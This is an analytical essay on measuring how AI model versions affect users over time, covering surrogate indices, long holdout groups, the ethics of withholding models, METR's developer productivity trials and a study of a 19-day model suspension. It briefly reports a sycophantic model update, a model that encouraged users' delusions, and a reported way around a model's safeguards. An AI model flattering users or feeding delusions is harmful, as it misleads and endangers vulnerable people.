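A developer could apply Google's method to an assistant by giving two groups different versions for six months, then giving both the same version and continuing to survey them. If a gap in loneliness closed within days, it came from using the model at the time. If it persisted, people's habits or friendships had probably changed. Surveys during the six months would still matter, because a model that makes people lonely only while they use it does harm but leaves no gap afterwards.

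### Predicting a year from two weeks

Most companies don't want to wait a year before a launch, so they predict the long-term effect from short-term measures, which statisticians call surrogates. For example, an analyst might first use older data to work out how people's activity in their first two weeks relates to their activity a year later. The analyst then uses that relationship to predict later activity for both groups in a new two-week test. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

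Netflix tested a simple surrogate index on 1,098 comparisons from 200 A/B tests (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*). The index used an outcome from the first 14 days to predict the average of the same outcome over 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the real 63-day results about 95% of the time.

That figure somewhat overstates how well the method predicts. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right that often. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, so the two results overlap. The predictions identified 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the full data. Following them would never have meant launching a change that the full data showed to be significantly worse. But two months is still a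 short time for measuring an effect on someone's friendships.

The method depends on two assumptions, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out. Comparability means that the relationship in the older data also holds in the new test. Surrogacy means that once we know the short-term measures, a person's group gives no further information about their long-term outcome, so the whole effect of the treatment has to pass through what the analyst measured in the first two weeks.

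A permanent change breaks the surrogacy assumption because the new model is still affecting people directly in month three and month ten. The usual method then estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when the short-term measurement ends, as *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2023) shows.

The error can be large. Suppose each month with a model adds 1 point to a person's loneliness score, and 80% of any added loneliness lasts into the next month. After one month the effect is 1 point. Older data would correctly show that a 1-point difference shrinks to 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09 points over the next eleven months, so the predicted effect at one year is 0.09. That is right for someone who gave up the model after a month. For someone who kept using it, the effect is

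1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹¹ ≈ 4.7 points

Tran and colleagues instead use the trial to estimate how people change from one period to the next while they have the treatment, then project those changes forward. In the example, the effects in a two-month trial would be 1 and 1.8 points, which is enough to work out the 80% and arrive at 4.7 points. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, tested a related method on two long experiments at the Chinese messaging service WeChat, each with over a million users. The method's estimates had, on average, about 60% less bias than those from two simpler ways of extrapolating.

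These projections assume that later months work like the early ones. They fail if people get used to the model in the fifth month, or if the company replaces it. Surrogates also tend to work only for changes similar to those in the older data. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't check surrogates without running some long experiments.

### One version or a year of updates

A comparison with a holdout group frozen for a year measures the combined effect of all the changes the company made that year, in the order people received them. These may include several model versions, a rewritten system prompt and a new memory feature, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of one model version.

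The total effect of the updates can be worth knowing, because each update may have an effect too small for its own test to detect. Adding up the results of the short tests almost always overstates that total, as Goetz-Weiss and Cai of the software company Datadog point out in *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments*. Companies mostly release versions that did well in testing, and some of those did well by luck.

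To isolate the effects of one version, a company needs more than one holdout group. Suppose it replaces version A with B in January and B with C in July, and randomly assigns people to four groups. The loneliness scores in this example are invented.

| Group | January to June | July to December | Loneliness in December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary users | B | C | 44 |
| Frozen on A | A | A | 41 |
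| Stayed on B | B | B | 45 |
| Skipped B | A | C | 43 |

Ordinary users end the year 3 points lonelier than people frozen on A, which is the combined effect of both updates. People who stayed on B end it 4 points lonelier than people frozen on A, so a year of B instead of A does more harm than the two updates combined. Ordinary users are 1 point less lonely than people who stayed on B, so moving to C helped. With only the group frozen on A, the company would know about the 3-point increase but not that B caused the harm and C undid some of it.

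Comparing people who skipped B with ordinary users gives a version of Google's test. By December both groups have the same model, and the 1-point gap between them is the remaining effect of ordinary users' six months on B. If the company can run only one extra group per release, it could leave a new random group one version behind each time and move its members up at the following release. This measures each version's effects only while it is current.

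*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the effect of model quality without a holdout. A new version may improve a lot at coding and only slightly at fiction, so programmers experience a bigger improvement than novelists. Comparing how use changes among people who mostly coded before the release and people who mostly wrote fiction might reveal the effect of quality. In simulated data, the method recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect before a correction for measurement error.

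Nobody has yet shown that this method works on real users, whose habits may be changing for other reasons. For example, a boom in programming jobs would look like an effect of the model's better coding. The method also can't detect effects that a version has on all its users equally, such as those of flattering programmers and novelists alike.

### Obstacles to a long holdout

Keeping a holdout group on an old model is expensive for a developer, which has to run the model, fix its security problems and support two sets of customers. The held-out users also miss any improvements, which may be unfair to them. Developers usually want to retire old models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT as part of removing older models that few people used.

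The group could be small, though. In the earlier survey example, a company would have to invite 126,000 people, which is only about 0.01% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

A holdout is also easiest to start while an A/B test is still running, because the company already has a random group without the change. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week test at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, in which 2,895 new customer service agents had an AI assistant and 3,045 did not. The test ended on 19 February 2024, and Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the next day. If it had withheld the assistant from a few hundred of them for a year, it could have learned whether using it that long made agents better or worse at the job.

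Held-out users may not stay on the old version. Some may use the new one through another account or at work, which shrinks the measured effect. Others may move to a rival assistant because theirs feels out of date, and the study then partly compares the new version with that rival instead of the old version.

People in the held-out group may also stop using the model, which can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people in each group are lonely and that the new version doesn't change this. In the held-out group, 200 people quit because the old model is bad at their work, and only 20 of them are lonely. Of the 800 who remain, 180 are lonely, or 22.5%, compared with 20% in the other group, so the new version appears to protect people from loneliness. The company can avoid this error by surveying everyone it originally assigned to the two groups, including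 those who have left, but people may not reply.

The two groups can respond to surveys at very different rates. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports a trial that offered an AI research tool to 2,212 people and withheld it from 552. Only 11% of those offered the tool completed the final survey and were included in the analysis, compared with 22% of the others. With so few replies, a small difference between the groups could easily be due to who answered rather than the effect of the tool.

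No AI developer appears to have published results from a group of users that it kept on an old model version for months, though some may run such holdouts privately. Google and Meta have long used holdouts in other products. In September 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes tools for A/B testing (Bowden, *OpenAI Acquires Statsig, Names Its Founder CTO of Applications*). But Tribbia, who works at Google, writes that many companies are unwilling to accept the practical problems of keeping some users on an old version.

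## Whether users may be kept on an older model or without one

Even a company willing to pay for a long holdout has to justify it to the users in it. They didn't choose the older model, they may be paying the same subscription as everyone else, and they may not know they are in a test.

### The case for withholding

Before a test, nobody knows which version is better for users. Anyone kept off OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, would probably have been better off.

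Releasing a version to everyone is also an experiment on people who haven't agreed to it, and it has no comparison group. If the new version slowly makes its users lonelier, the company may never find out, and may build the next version the same way. A 1% holdout helps mainly by letting the company learn of the harm and reverse it. It spares few people from a bad release, since the other 99% still get it.

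Medical researchers justify random assignment by clinical equipoise, meaning that experts in the field are uncertain which of two treatments is better. An individual doctor may favor one, but while the profession is undecided, researchers aren't knowingly giving either group worse care. Developers don't seem to publish comparisons of users' welfare, so there is usually real uncertainty about which group of users would do better on an outcome like loneliness.

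Many people object to such comparisons anyway. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, asked Americans to judge a hospital director who wants to prevent infections. Some read that the director prints safety precautions on doctors' badges, and others read that he or she puts them on posters. A third group read that the director randomly assigns patients to one or the other to see which works better. On a 5-point scale of appropriateness, the badges scored 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment scored 2.74.

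This pattern is known as the A/B illusion. Across four of the experiments, 18% of people who read about a random comparison complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% made that complaint about a policy imposed on everyone, although nobody had consented to that either. In a real case, the education company Pearson drew criticism for randomly giving schools software with or without encouraging messages. Students without the messages attempted more problems, so adding the messages for everyone would probably have made the software worse without drawing complaints.

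Other researchers dispute how common the illusion is. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, give the example of a dessert with dairy and another with peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is a problem for 30%, but a random choice between the two is a problem for 60%. People may likewise object to an experiment because they dislike one of the policies in it. When Dietvorst and colleagues allowed for this, the aversion to experiments disappeared in the seven scenarios they reanalysed.

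Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people judge two policies and an experiment comparing them. About 24% objected to the experiment while accepting both policies. Of the three options, 44% of people thought the experiment was the worst and 37% thought it was the best. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, only one of seven later studies found an aversion to experiments, and it was the one that repeated an original experiment exactly. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the other six changed so many details at once that nobody can tell which ones mattered.

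The aversion therefore seems real but far from universal. How common it is matters to a company worried about a backlash, but not to the moral argument, because the number of people who share an objection doesn't affect whether it is consistent.

### What the Facebook dispute adds

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Facebook's study of emotional contagion, published in 2014. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* reports that researchers randomly assigned 700,000 users to see slightly more positive language in their feeds for a week, slightly more negative language, or no change. The researchers were testing whether the emotions people saw would affect the emotions they expressed.

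Meyer and colleagues list the outcry among their examples of the A/B illusion. Dietvorst and colleagues disagree, arguing that the famous controversies arose because the experiments included something objectionable in itself. Dietvorst and colleagues seem to be right about the Facebook case. Many people would presumably have objected if Facebook had made everyone's feed gloomier, so they weren't inconsistent in objecting to the experiment.

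Under the test this dispute suggests, an AI company must be willing to give each version to everyone. An ordinary holdout usually passes, because everyone had the old version last month and the company is about to give everyone the new one. A company that made a model colder or more flattering purely to study the effect on users would fail, and would need their informed consent, as the trials of warm and sycophantic chatbots had.

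### The case against withholding

Showing that critics are inconsistent doesn't settle what companies should do, because critics could become consistent either by accepting random comparisons without consent or by demanding consent for major releases too. Meyer and colleagues themselves say it is often perfectly reasonable to insist on consent before someone imposes an untested policy. Few users read an assistant's terms of service, so a clause there about "product research" is a poor substitute for consent.

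The argument from uncertainty also weakens with time. At the start of a test, neither version has a record. After six months, the company may have good evidence that the new version is better, and if it then continues the test, it is knowingly giving some people the worse product. But a long holdout is meant to measure effects that take months to appear. Harm can build up over the same months, and moving people to the better version at the end may not undo it.

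The company is also poorly placed to judge its own uncertainty, because it has internal test results that users haven't seen and it benefits from the experiment. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop listed "withholding a better experience from some members" among the drawbacks of long tests, but agreed that a few such tests are often worth it. The benefit they were discussing was better decisions by the platform, and users gain only if those decisions serve them too.

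Someone who pays for the company's best model, and is given last year's without being told, has also lost part of what they paid for. A refund would make up for that, but it would do less for vulnerable people. Random assignment puts them in both groups in proportion to their numbers, including people in a mental health crisis who could not give meaningful consent even if the company asked for it.

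### A safety fix, a capability gain and a change of personality

How much these arguments matter depends on the change. Suppose a company finds that its model sometimes encourages users' delusions, and it has a safety fix that makes this much less frequent. Experts wouldn't doubt that the fixed version is better, so there is no equipoise and the company shouldn't keep anyone on the older one.

The problem remains even with a small holdout. In a group of 126,000, as in the earlier survey example, about 88 people would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in any given week at OpenAI's estimated rate.

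Calling a change a safety fix doesn't show that it helps, though. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that OpenAI added guardrails to later models to detect potential health concerns and discourage social relationships with the chatbot. Some users experienced these guardrails as a loss, and it is unclear whether discouraging such relationships makes people less lonely. A company could fix the known danger for everyone and randomise only the changes whose benefit is uncertain, such as how firmly the model steers people towards their friends.

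Experts may be certain about one effect of a more capable version and uncertain about another. A version that writes much better code will help programmers at work, but nobody knows whether a year of using it will leave them more or less skilled. Meyer and colleagues accept that people can reasonably refuse a trial when its treatments involve trade-offs of this kind. Their example is a trial comparing mastectomy with lumpectomy for breast cancer, where women could prefer the side effects of one operation even if both worked equally well. Programmers could likewise prefer a sure benefit now to an uncertain one later. Withholding the version for a week or two does them little harm, but a year-long holdout needs their agreement and probably some compensation, because a freelancer on the old version might lose work to competitors on the new one.

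Equipoise, or uncertainty about which version is better for users, is most plausible for a change of personality. Users disagree about which personality they prefer, and what people like is a poor guide to what is good for them. Before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people. Some begged the company to keep it and others tried to build their own copies, so they would have welcomed a place in the group kept on the old model.

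But strong preferences make random assignment harder to defend, even when nobody knows which version is healthier. The clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some socially isolated users might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some could grieve its loss as they would a friend's. Staying on the older model might also deepen their attachment, as happened over a month with the warm models in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

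When a company has already decided to retire a model, it could hold a lottery among the people who ask to keep it, and let the winners use it for six more months. The rest would lose it, as they would have without the study, and comparing the two groups would show how losing a favourite model affects people. But the lottery would be wrong if the company was retiring the model because it harmed users like these.

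### When people refuse to go without

Refusal can spoil a study even when everyone has consented. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this in its experiments with experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). The developers chose tasks from their own projects and described each one in advance. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and compared how long the two sets of tasks took.

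| Group | Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the first trial, AI slowed the developers down. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that they had expected it to save 24% of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. Their impressions therefore could not replace a comparison group.

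The second trial began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. Both of its estimates point to a speed-up, but both confidence intervals include zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider its data unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

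If developers keep the tasks best suited to AI out of a trial, the measured saving will be too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, six would take 9.5 hours each and the other four would take 4 hours each, cutting the total from 100 hours to 73, a saving of 27%. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the saving on the remaining six is only 5%. Random assignment gives the right answer for those six tasks, but the trial has no data on the other four.

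Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest of these tasks, the average time without AI looks too short, which again understates the benefit of AI. METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speed-up for these developers.

That conclusion assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, although in the first trial they were wrong about whether it helped at all. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by TFD (2026), gives METR some support. AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation and didn't report confidence intervals.

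TFD also made a rough correction for the missing data. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the cases in the data where AI helped most. This raised the overall speed-up from 6% to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high figure. The assumption about tasks looks particularly generous, since METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks withheld.

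The two trials can't show how much AI improved between them. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 for the second, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Only 10 of the original 16 came back. More developers were running several AI agents at once, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken. Selection affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes keeping out tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. METR still thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this on conversations with them and calls its own data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

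METR has since looked for other evidence, and between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The typical respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this figure with caution, partly because it had a language model estimate the salaries. It proposes repeating the question and, with some probability, actually removing people's access for the month.

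If the figure is roughly right, paying a comparison group of 1,570 people 29% of a $10,000 monthly salary would cost about $4.6 million a month. METR expects that trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of doing tasks without AI grows.

Other designs reduce one kind of refusal but have their own drawbacks. METR could randomise whole developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody could then withhold particular tasks, but more people would probably refuse to join. If METR set the tasks itself, developers couldn't leave out the ones that suit AI best, but the results might not apply to their normal work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions automated analysis of coding-agent transcripts. Nobody would have to give up AI for this, but the transcripts don't show how the same work would have gone without it.

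People who agree to go without AI may use it anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that comparison groups in online studies are likely to use freely available AI tools, and recommends checking that they haven't. People give up much less by staying on last month's version than by going without AI, so noncompliance should be less of a problem when the comparison group uses an older version, at least until that version falls far behind.

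### Ways to withhold less

A company can give users access to a new version in random order. If it lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone on release day, some people have to wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose them. Everyone eventually gets the new version, but the comparison with people who don't have it ends once the last group receives it. A six-week queue could reveal an early change in mood, but not what a year of use does to someone's friendships. If the company could have served everyone at once, the queue is a short holdout and needs the same justification as any other.

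For long studies, an opt-in panel is probably the best compromise. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website about medical research, suggests telling patients "we don't know if A or B is better" and asking whether they would help find out. An AI company could say the same to its users, offer them a discount, and let them leave at any time. Panel members could agree in advance not to know which version they have until the study ends, so that their expectations don't affect their answers. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends this kind of debriefing when telling people beforehand would distort an experiment.

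The panel could also be fairly small. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes 6,300 replies per group, so a company would need 10,500 members per group if 60% of them replied. The panel would have the same weakness METR encountered. Random assignment among volunteers gives a sound estimate for volunteers, but people who are unwilling to lose a particular model won't volunteer, and they may be the ones it affects most. The company could at least use its logs to check how far the panel's habits differ from those of other users.

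Randomised encouragement doesn't deny any user either version of a model. The company lets everyone choose between the two and sends a random half a message suggesting they try the new one. Comparing the two halves gives the complier effect, as with any randomised offer. OpenAI could have done this in the months when paying users could choose between GPT-4o and its successors.

Encouragement requires a much larger sample. If the prompt raises use of the new version by 10 percentage points, the difference between the groups is only a tenth of the effect of use, so the sample needed grows a hundredfold, from 6,300 replies per group to about 630,000. The result also applies only to people whom a prompt can persuade, so it would reveal little about GPT-4o's most devoted users. Encouragement may also harm users, since the company could be steering them towards the worse version.

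A stopping rule lets the company act on evidence that builds up during the test. Before the test starts, the company decides what result would end it, then checks the data at set intervals. Each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. If the versions don't differ, twelve monthly checks at the usual 5% threshold carry about a one in five risk of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold reduces that risk but leaves people on a harmful version for longer, so a company might reasonably require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare a benefit. No stopping rule will reliably catch rare harms in a small panel, because a handful of extra crises looks like chance, so someone would have to review each serious case as it occurs.

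Independent reviewers could decide whether the uncertainty is genuine, whether a change counts as a safety fix, and when to stop the comparison. They would need access to the company's internal results, because a reviewer who sees only the proposal can't tell whether the company already knows the answer. When a fix corrects a known danger, the company can often apply it to both groups, for example by adding the same filter to the old and new versions. The comparison then no longer measures the effect of the fix, but it can still measure the effects of the other differences between the versions.

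## The 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, its newest model, from every user. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July. The suspension was useful to researchers because its dates were unrelated to how any user's work was going, and because no company would cut off all its customers for a study.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, saying that the model's lead over the company's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and a closely related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both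 models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which worried the government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method. The classifier also sent more routine coding and debugging requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At first, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. The testing group BridgeMind, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, reran its tests and found that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has confirmed that figure, but the model was clearly somewhat different after the suspension.

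### Comparing developers with themselves

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied the suspension using GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Programmers there propose changes to a project, and someone with permission can merge them, or add them to the project. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, credits the model by name in its work by default, and some developers' descriptions of their changes include that credit.

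Hua found 297 developers with changes that named Fable 5 in the three days after its release. The comparison group was 8,908 developers whose changes named Opus 4.8 but never named Fable 5 in the samples Hua checked. Hua measured the merge rate, the share of changes that developers merged within seven days.

| Period | Dates | Share of the Fable group's changes that named Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
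| Before the release | 26 May to 9 June | Not yet available |
| Release | 9 to 12 June | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 15 to 30 June | 0.9% |
| Return | 2 to 15 July | 26.9% |

Hua left gaps between the periods because changes that developers opened just after a switch might contain code they had written with the previous model.

The analysis is a difference-in-differences with more than two dates. Let *M* be 1 if developers merged a change within seven days and 0 if they didn't. In simplified notation, the regression is

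*M* = *a*(developer) + *d*(day) + *b*₀ × [Fable group, before release] + *b*₁ × [Fable group, release] + *b*₂ × [Fable group, return] + error

Each bracket equals 1 for changes that fit its description and 0 for all others. The suspension has no bracket because it is the baseline. So *b*₁ is the Fable group's merge rate during the release minus its rate during the suspension, minus the same difference for the comparison group. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 is the average of *b*₁ and *b*₂.

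The term *a*(developer) is a developer fixed effect, which gives each developer their own baseline. Suppose two developers open equal numbers of changes, and one always merges 99% of theirs while the other always merges 80%. If the second developer goes on holiday during the suspension, the group's raw merge rate rises from 89.5% to 99%, although neither developer's own rate has changed. With fixed effects, the regression compares each developer with their own record, so constant differences between developers don't affect the estimate.

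These differences are large in practice. Hua collected changes from seven Wednesdays in July and August, when both models were available. Developers merged 91.7% of the changes that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5, which makes the older model look better. Among changes by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 percentage points, which chance could easily explain.

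The term *d*(day) is a date fixed effect, which gives each calendar day its own baseline. A GitHub fault that delays merging one Tuesday delays both groups, so the date effect absorbs it. When Fable 5's users moved to Opus 4.8, they may have slowed it down for everyone. The date effect also absorbs any such slowdown that both groups shared, so the estimate leaves out this possible harm from the suspension.

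### Losing the model and getting it back

Fixed effects can't remove a change that affects only one group and only from a certain date. Suppose that in mid-June a large project popular with the Fable group tightens its rules for unrelated reasons, and the group's merge rate falls permanently by 2 points. A study that covered only the withdrawal would attribute those 2 points to the loss of Fable 5.

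In a withdrawal-and-return design, the same people lose the model and later regain it, which gives the researcher two comparisons. In this example the merge rate doesn't recover in July, so the estimate from the return is 0. Averaging the two estimates halves the error to 1 point, and the disagreement between them is a sign that something other than the model may have affected the merge rate. Another cause could bias both estimates in the same way only if it mainly affected Fable 5's users, began around 12 June and ended around 1 July.

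A steady drift also mostly cancels out when *b*₁ and *b*₂ are averaged. The middle of the release period came about 12 days before the middle of the suspension, and the middle of the return period about 16 days after it. If the Fable group's merge rate were rising by 1 point a week relative to the comparison group's, *b*₁ would be about 1.7 points too low and *b*₂ about 2.3 points too high, so their average would be only 0.3 points too high.

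The return in July provides a less reliable comparison than the withdrawal, because the product was somewhat different and other conditions had changed. Fable 5 came back with its new classifier and a cap on use, the day after Anthropic released another model, Claude Sonnet 5, and three days before a US public holiday.

### The estimate and its placebo

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Allowing for a steady drift in the Fable group changed the estimate to 1.6.

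Developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything when they had access to it. To estimate the effect of using it, we can divide the effect of having access by the difference in use, as we do to estimate the complier effect of an offer. Fable 5's share of changes averaged 54.6% over the release and return periods, 53.7 points higher than during the suspension.

1.4 ÷ 0.537 ≈ 2.6 points

Hua reports an effect of 2.7 points per change that used Fable 5 (interval −2.6 to +8.0), and rounding accounts for the difference. The result depends on how accurately the credits record use. In the return period, another 33.7% of the Fable group's changes credited Claude without naming a model, mostly because of one developer's custom footer. If Fable 5 had written all of those, the change in use would be about 71 points and the effect per use would be about 2 points.

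The two comparisons also fit together poorly. Hua's separate estimates per use are 0.8 points for the release and 8.5 for the return. Multiplying each by the change in use gives *b*₁ ≈ 0.7 and *b*₂ ≈ 2.2. If Fable 5 was raising the merge rate, its effect should have been about three times as large during the release, when developers used it three times as often. Instead, the estimated effect is larger for the return. Both estimates are so imprecise that chance could explain the mismatch, but it is a reason to doubt that Fable 5 caused even the 1.4 points.

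The placebo test compares the period before the release with the suspension period. The Fable group didn't have the model in either period, so *b*₀ should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, so the study passes the test, but the placebo estimate is larger than the effect the study was meant to detect.

The estimate therefore depends on the baseline. The merge rate was 1.4 points higher with Fable 5 available than during the suspension, and 2.6 points higher during the suspension than before the release. If Hua had used the weeks before the release as the baseline, the estimate would have been about 4 points.

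### Five upgrades that developers chose

The suspension lasted less than three weeks, so Hua repeated the analysis on five ordinary upgrades between April and September 2026. In total, 1,208 developers switched from an older model to a newer one. Hua compared their merge rates in the week before and the week after each release, again with developer fixed effects. The table also shows how much better each new model did on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems from real software projects.

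| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Change in merge rate (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 | −9.7 to 1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 to 1.6 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 | −2.3 to 0.7 |
| Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 | −5.9 to 2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 | −7.8 to 0.9 |

The weighted average is −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. For comparison, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 on the same test by 10.8 points.

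This estimate is more precise than the one from the suspension, but the design is weaker because developers chose whether to switch. Hua argues that people who switch early are probably better at using new tools, which would bias the estimate upwards, but the merge rate didn't rise. Outside events can also affect the estimate, as when a quality problem in Claude Code between 16 and 20 April overlapped with the release of Opus 4.7. Subtracting the change among developers who didn't switch gives −1.1 points, with a wider interval from −3.1 to +0.9. A week may also be too short for people to learn what a new model does well.

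### A merge rate with little room to rise

During the suspension, the Fable group merged 91.8% of its changes within seven days, including changes that named no model. Even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only 8.2 points. This is a ceiling effect, in which a real improvement can barely change an outcome that is already near its maximum.

If Fable 5 prevented a fifth of failed changes, many developers would pay for it, but the merge rate would rise by only 1.6 points, which is well inside the interval. The upper end of the per-use interval, 8.0 points, would mean preventing almost every failure. The suspension data alone are therefore compatible with a very useful model, a useless one or a slightly harmful one.

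The upgrades narrow this range. Developers merged 95.0% of their changes in the week before switching, which left 5 points to gain. The upper end of the pooled interval is 0.2 points, equivalent to merging 4% of the changes that would otherwise have gone unmerged. After subtracting the change among non-switchers, the upper end is 0.9 points, or 18%. However, about 84% of the developers who switched had merged all their changes that week, so most of them couldn't have improved. Among those with at least one unmerged change that week, the merge rate changed by −1.3 points relative to non-switchers, but the interval runs from −6.9 to +4.3.

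Hua also checked outcomes with more room to rise. About three quarters of changes merged within an hour, and access to Fable 5 didn't alter this share, although the interval extends 5.8 points either way. The number of changes developers merged per week, which has no upper limit, rose by 2.4% after the upgrades, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This is the study's most informative result on productivity. It makes a doubling of output very unlikely but is consistent with a gain of several per cent.

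### What happens before a merge

In Hua's sample, the developers who wrote the changes also did almost all of the merging, and the median change waited less than half an hour to be merged. A merge therefore mainly shows that the developer thought the work was finished, and is weak evidence of what an independent reviewer would have thought.

Most of a model's contribution comes before the developer opens the change. If a feature takes two hours with Fable 5 and four with Opus 4.8, the developer may well merge it either way, and the merge rate would then be 100% with both models. The weekly count would rise if the developer spent the two spare hours on more changes, but not if they stopped work early. An experiment that Hua cites measured time directly and found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for a task by about 8%.

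Developers may also attempt harder work when they have a better model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic recommended customers give Fable 5 "their most challenging work". If a developer merges nine out of ten easy changes with Opus 4.8 and nine out of ten hard ones with Fable 5, the merge rate stays at 90% even though the developer is completing harder work.

Hua found little sign that the changes naming Fable 5 involved harder tasks. They had descriptions of similar length, were about as likely to add a new feature, and altered about 16% more lines of code (interval −9% to +48%). But these are crude measures of difficulty, since a one-line fix can take days to find.

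The evidence on quality is also weak. Developers later reversed 0.30% of merged changes with either model, but that was only 17 changes in all. In a sample of the Fable group's changes, automated test failures were 6.4 percentage points more common when Fable 5 was available. That estimate has no comparison group, and the failure rate varied between 8% and 40% from one period to another, so Hua treats the estimate as supplementary.

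Hua's preferred explanation is that developers mostly give AI tools tasks that the older model could already do. This is plausible, and if it's right, the better model made little difference to those tasks. But a model that saved everyone an hour a day could have produced the same merge rates. The claim in the study's title, that better models "did not get more work done", is therefore stronger than its evidence. The study found no effect on whether developers merged their changes, but a better model might help in several ways that merge rates wouldn't show.

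### Which developers and changes the estimate covers

The release period lasted three days, and Hua chose the Fable group because they used the model in those days. This guaranteed a high rate of use at the start and selected unusually keen users. During the release, 16.5% of the group's changes carried a credit to Claude, compared with 6.7% both before the release and during the suspension. The release period may be a poor guide to how the same people normally work.

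Someone who appears only in the release period can't be compared directly with the suspension, so far fewer than 297 people contribute directly to the before-and-after comparison. Only 84 of them opened a change that credited Claude during the suspension, and only 52 opened changes naming a model in both the suspension and the return. Hua calculates that reliably detecting a 3-point change requires 650 to 1,500 developers who switch.

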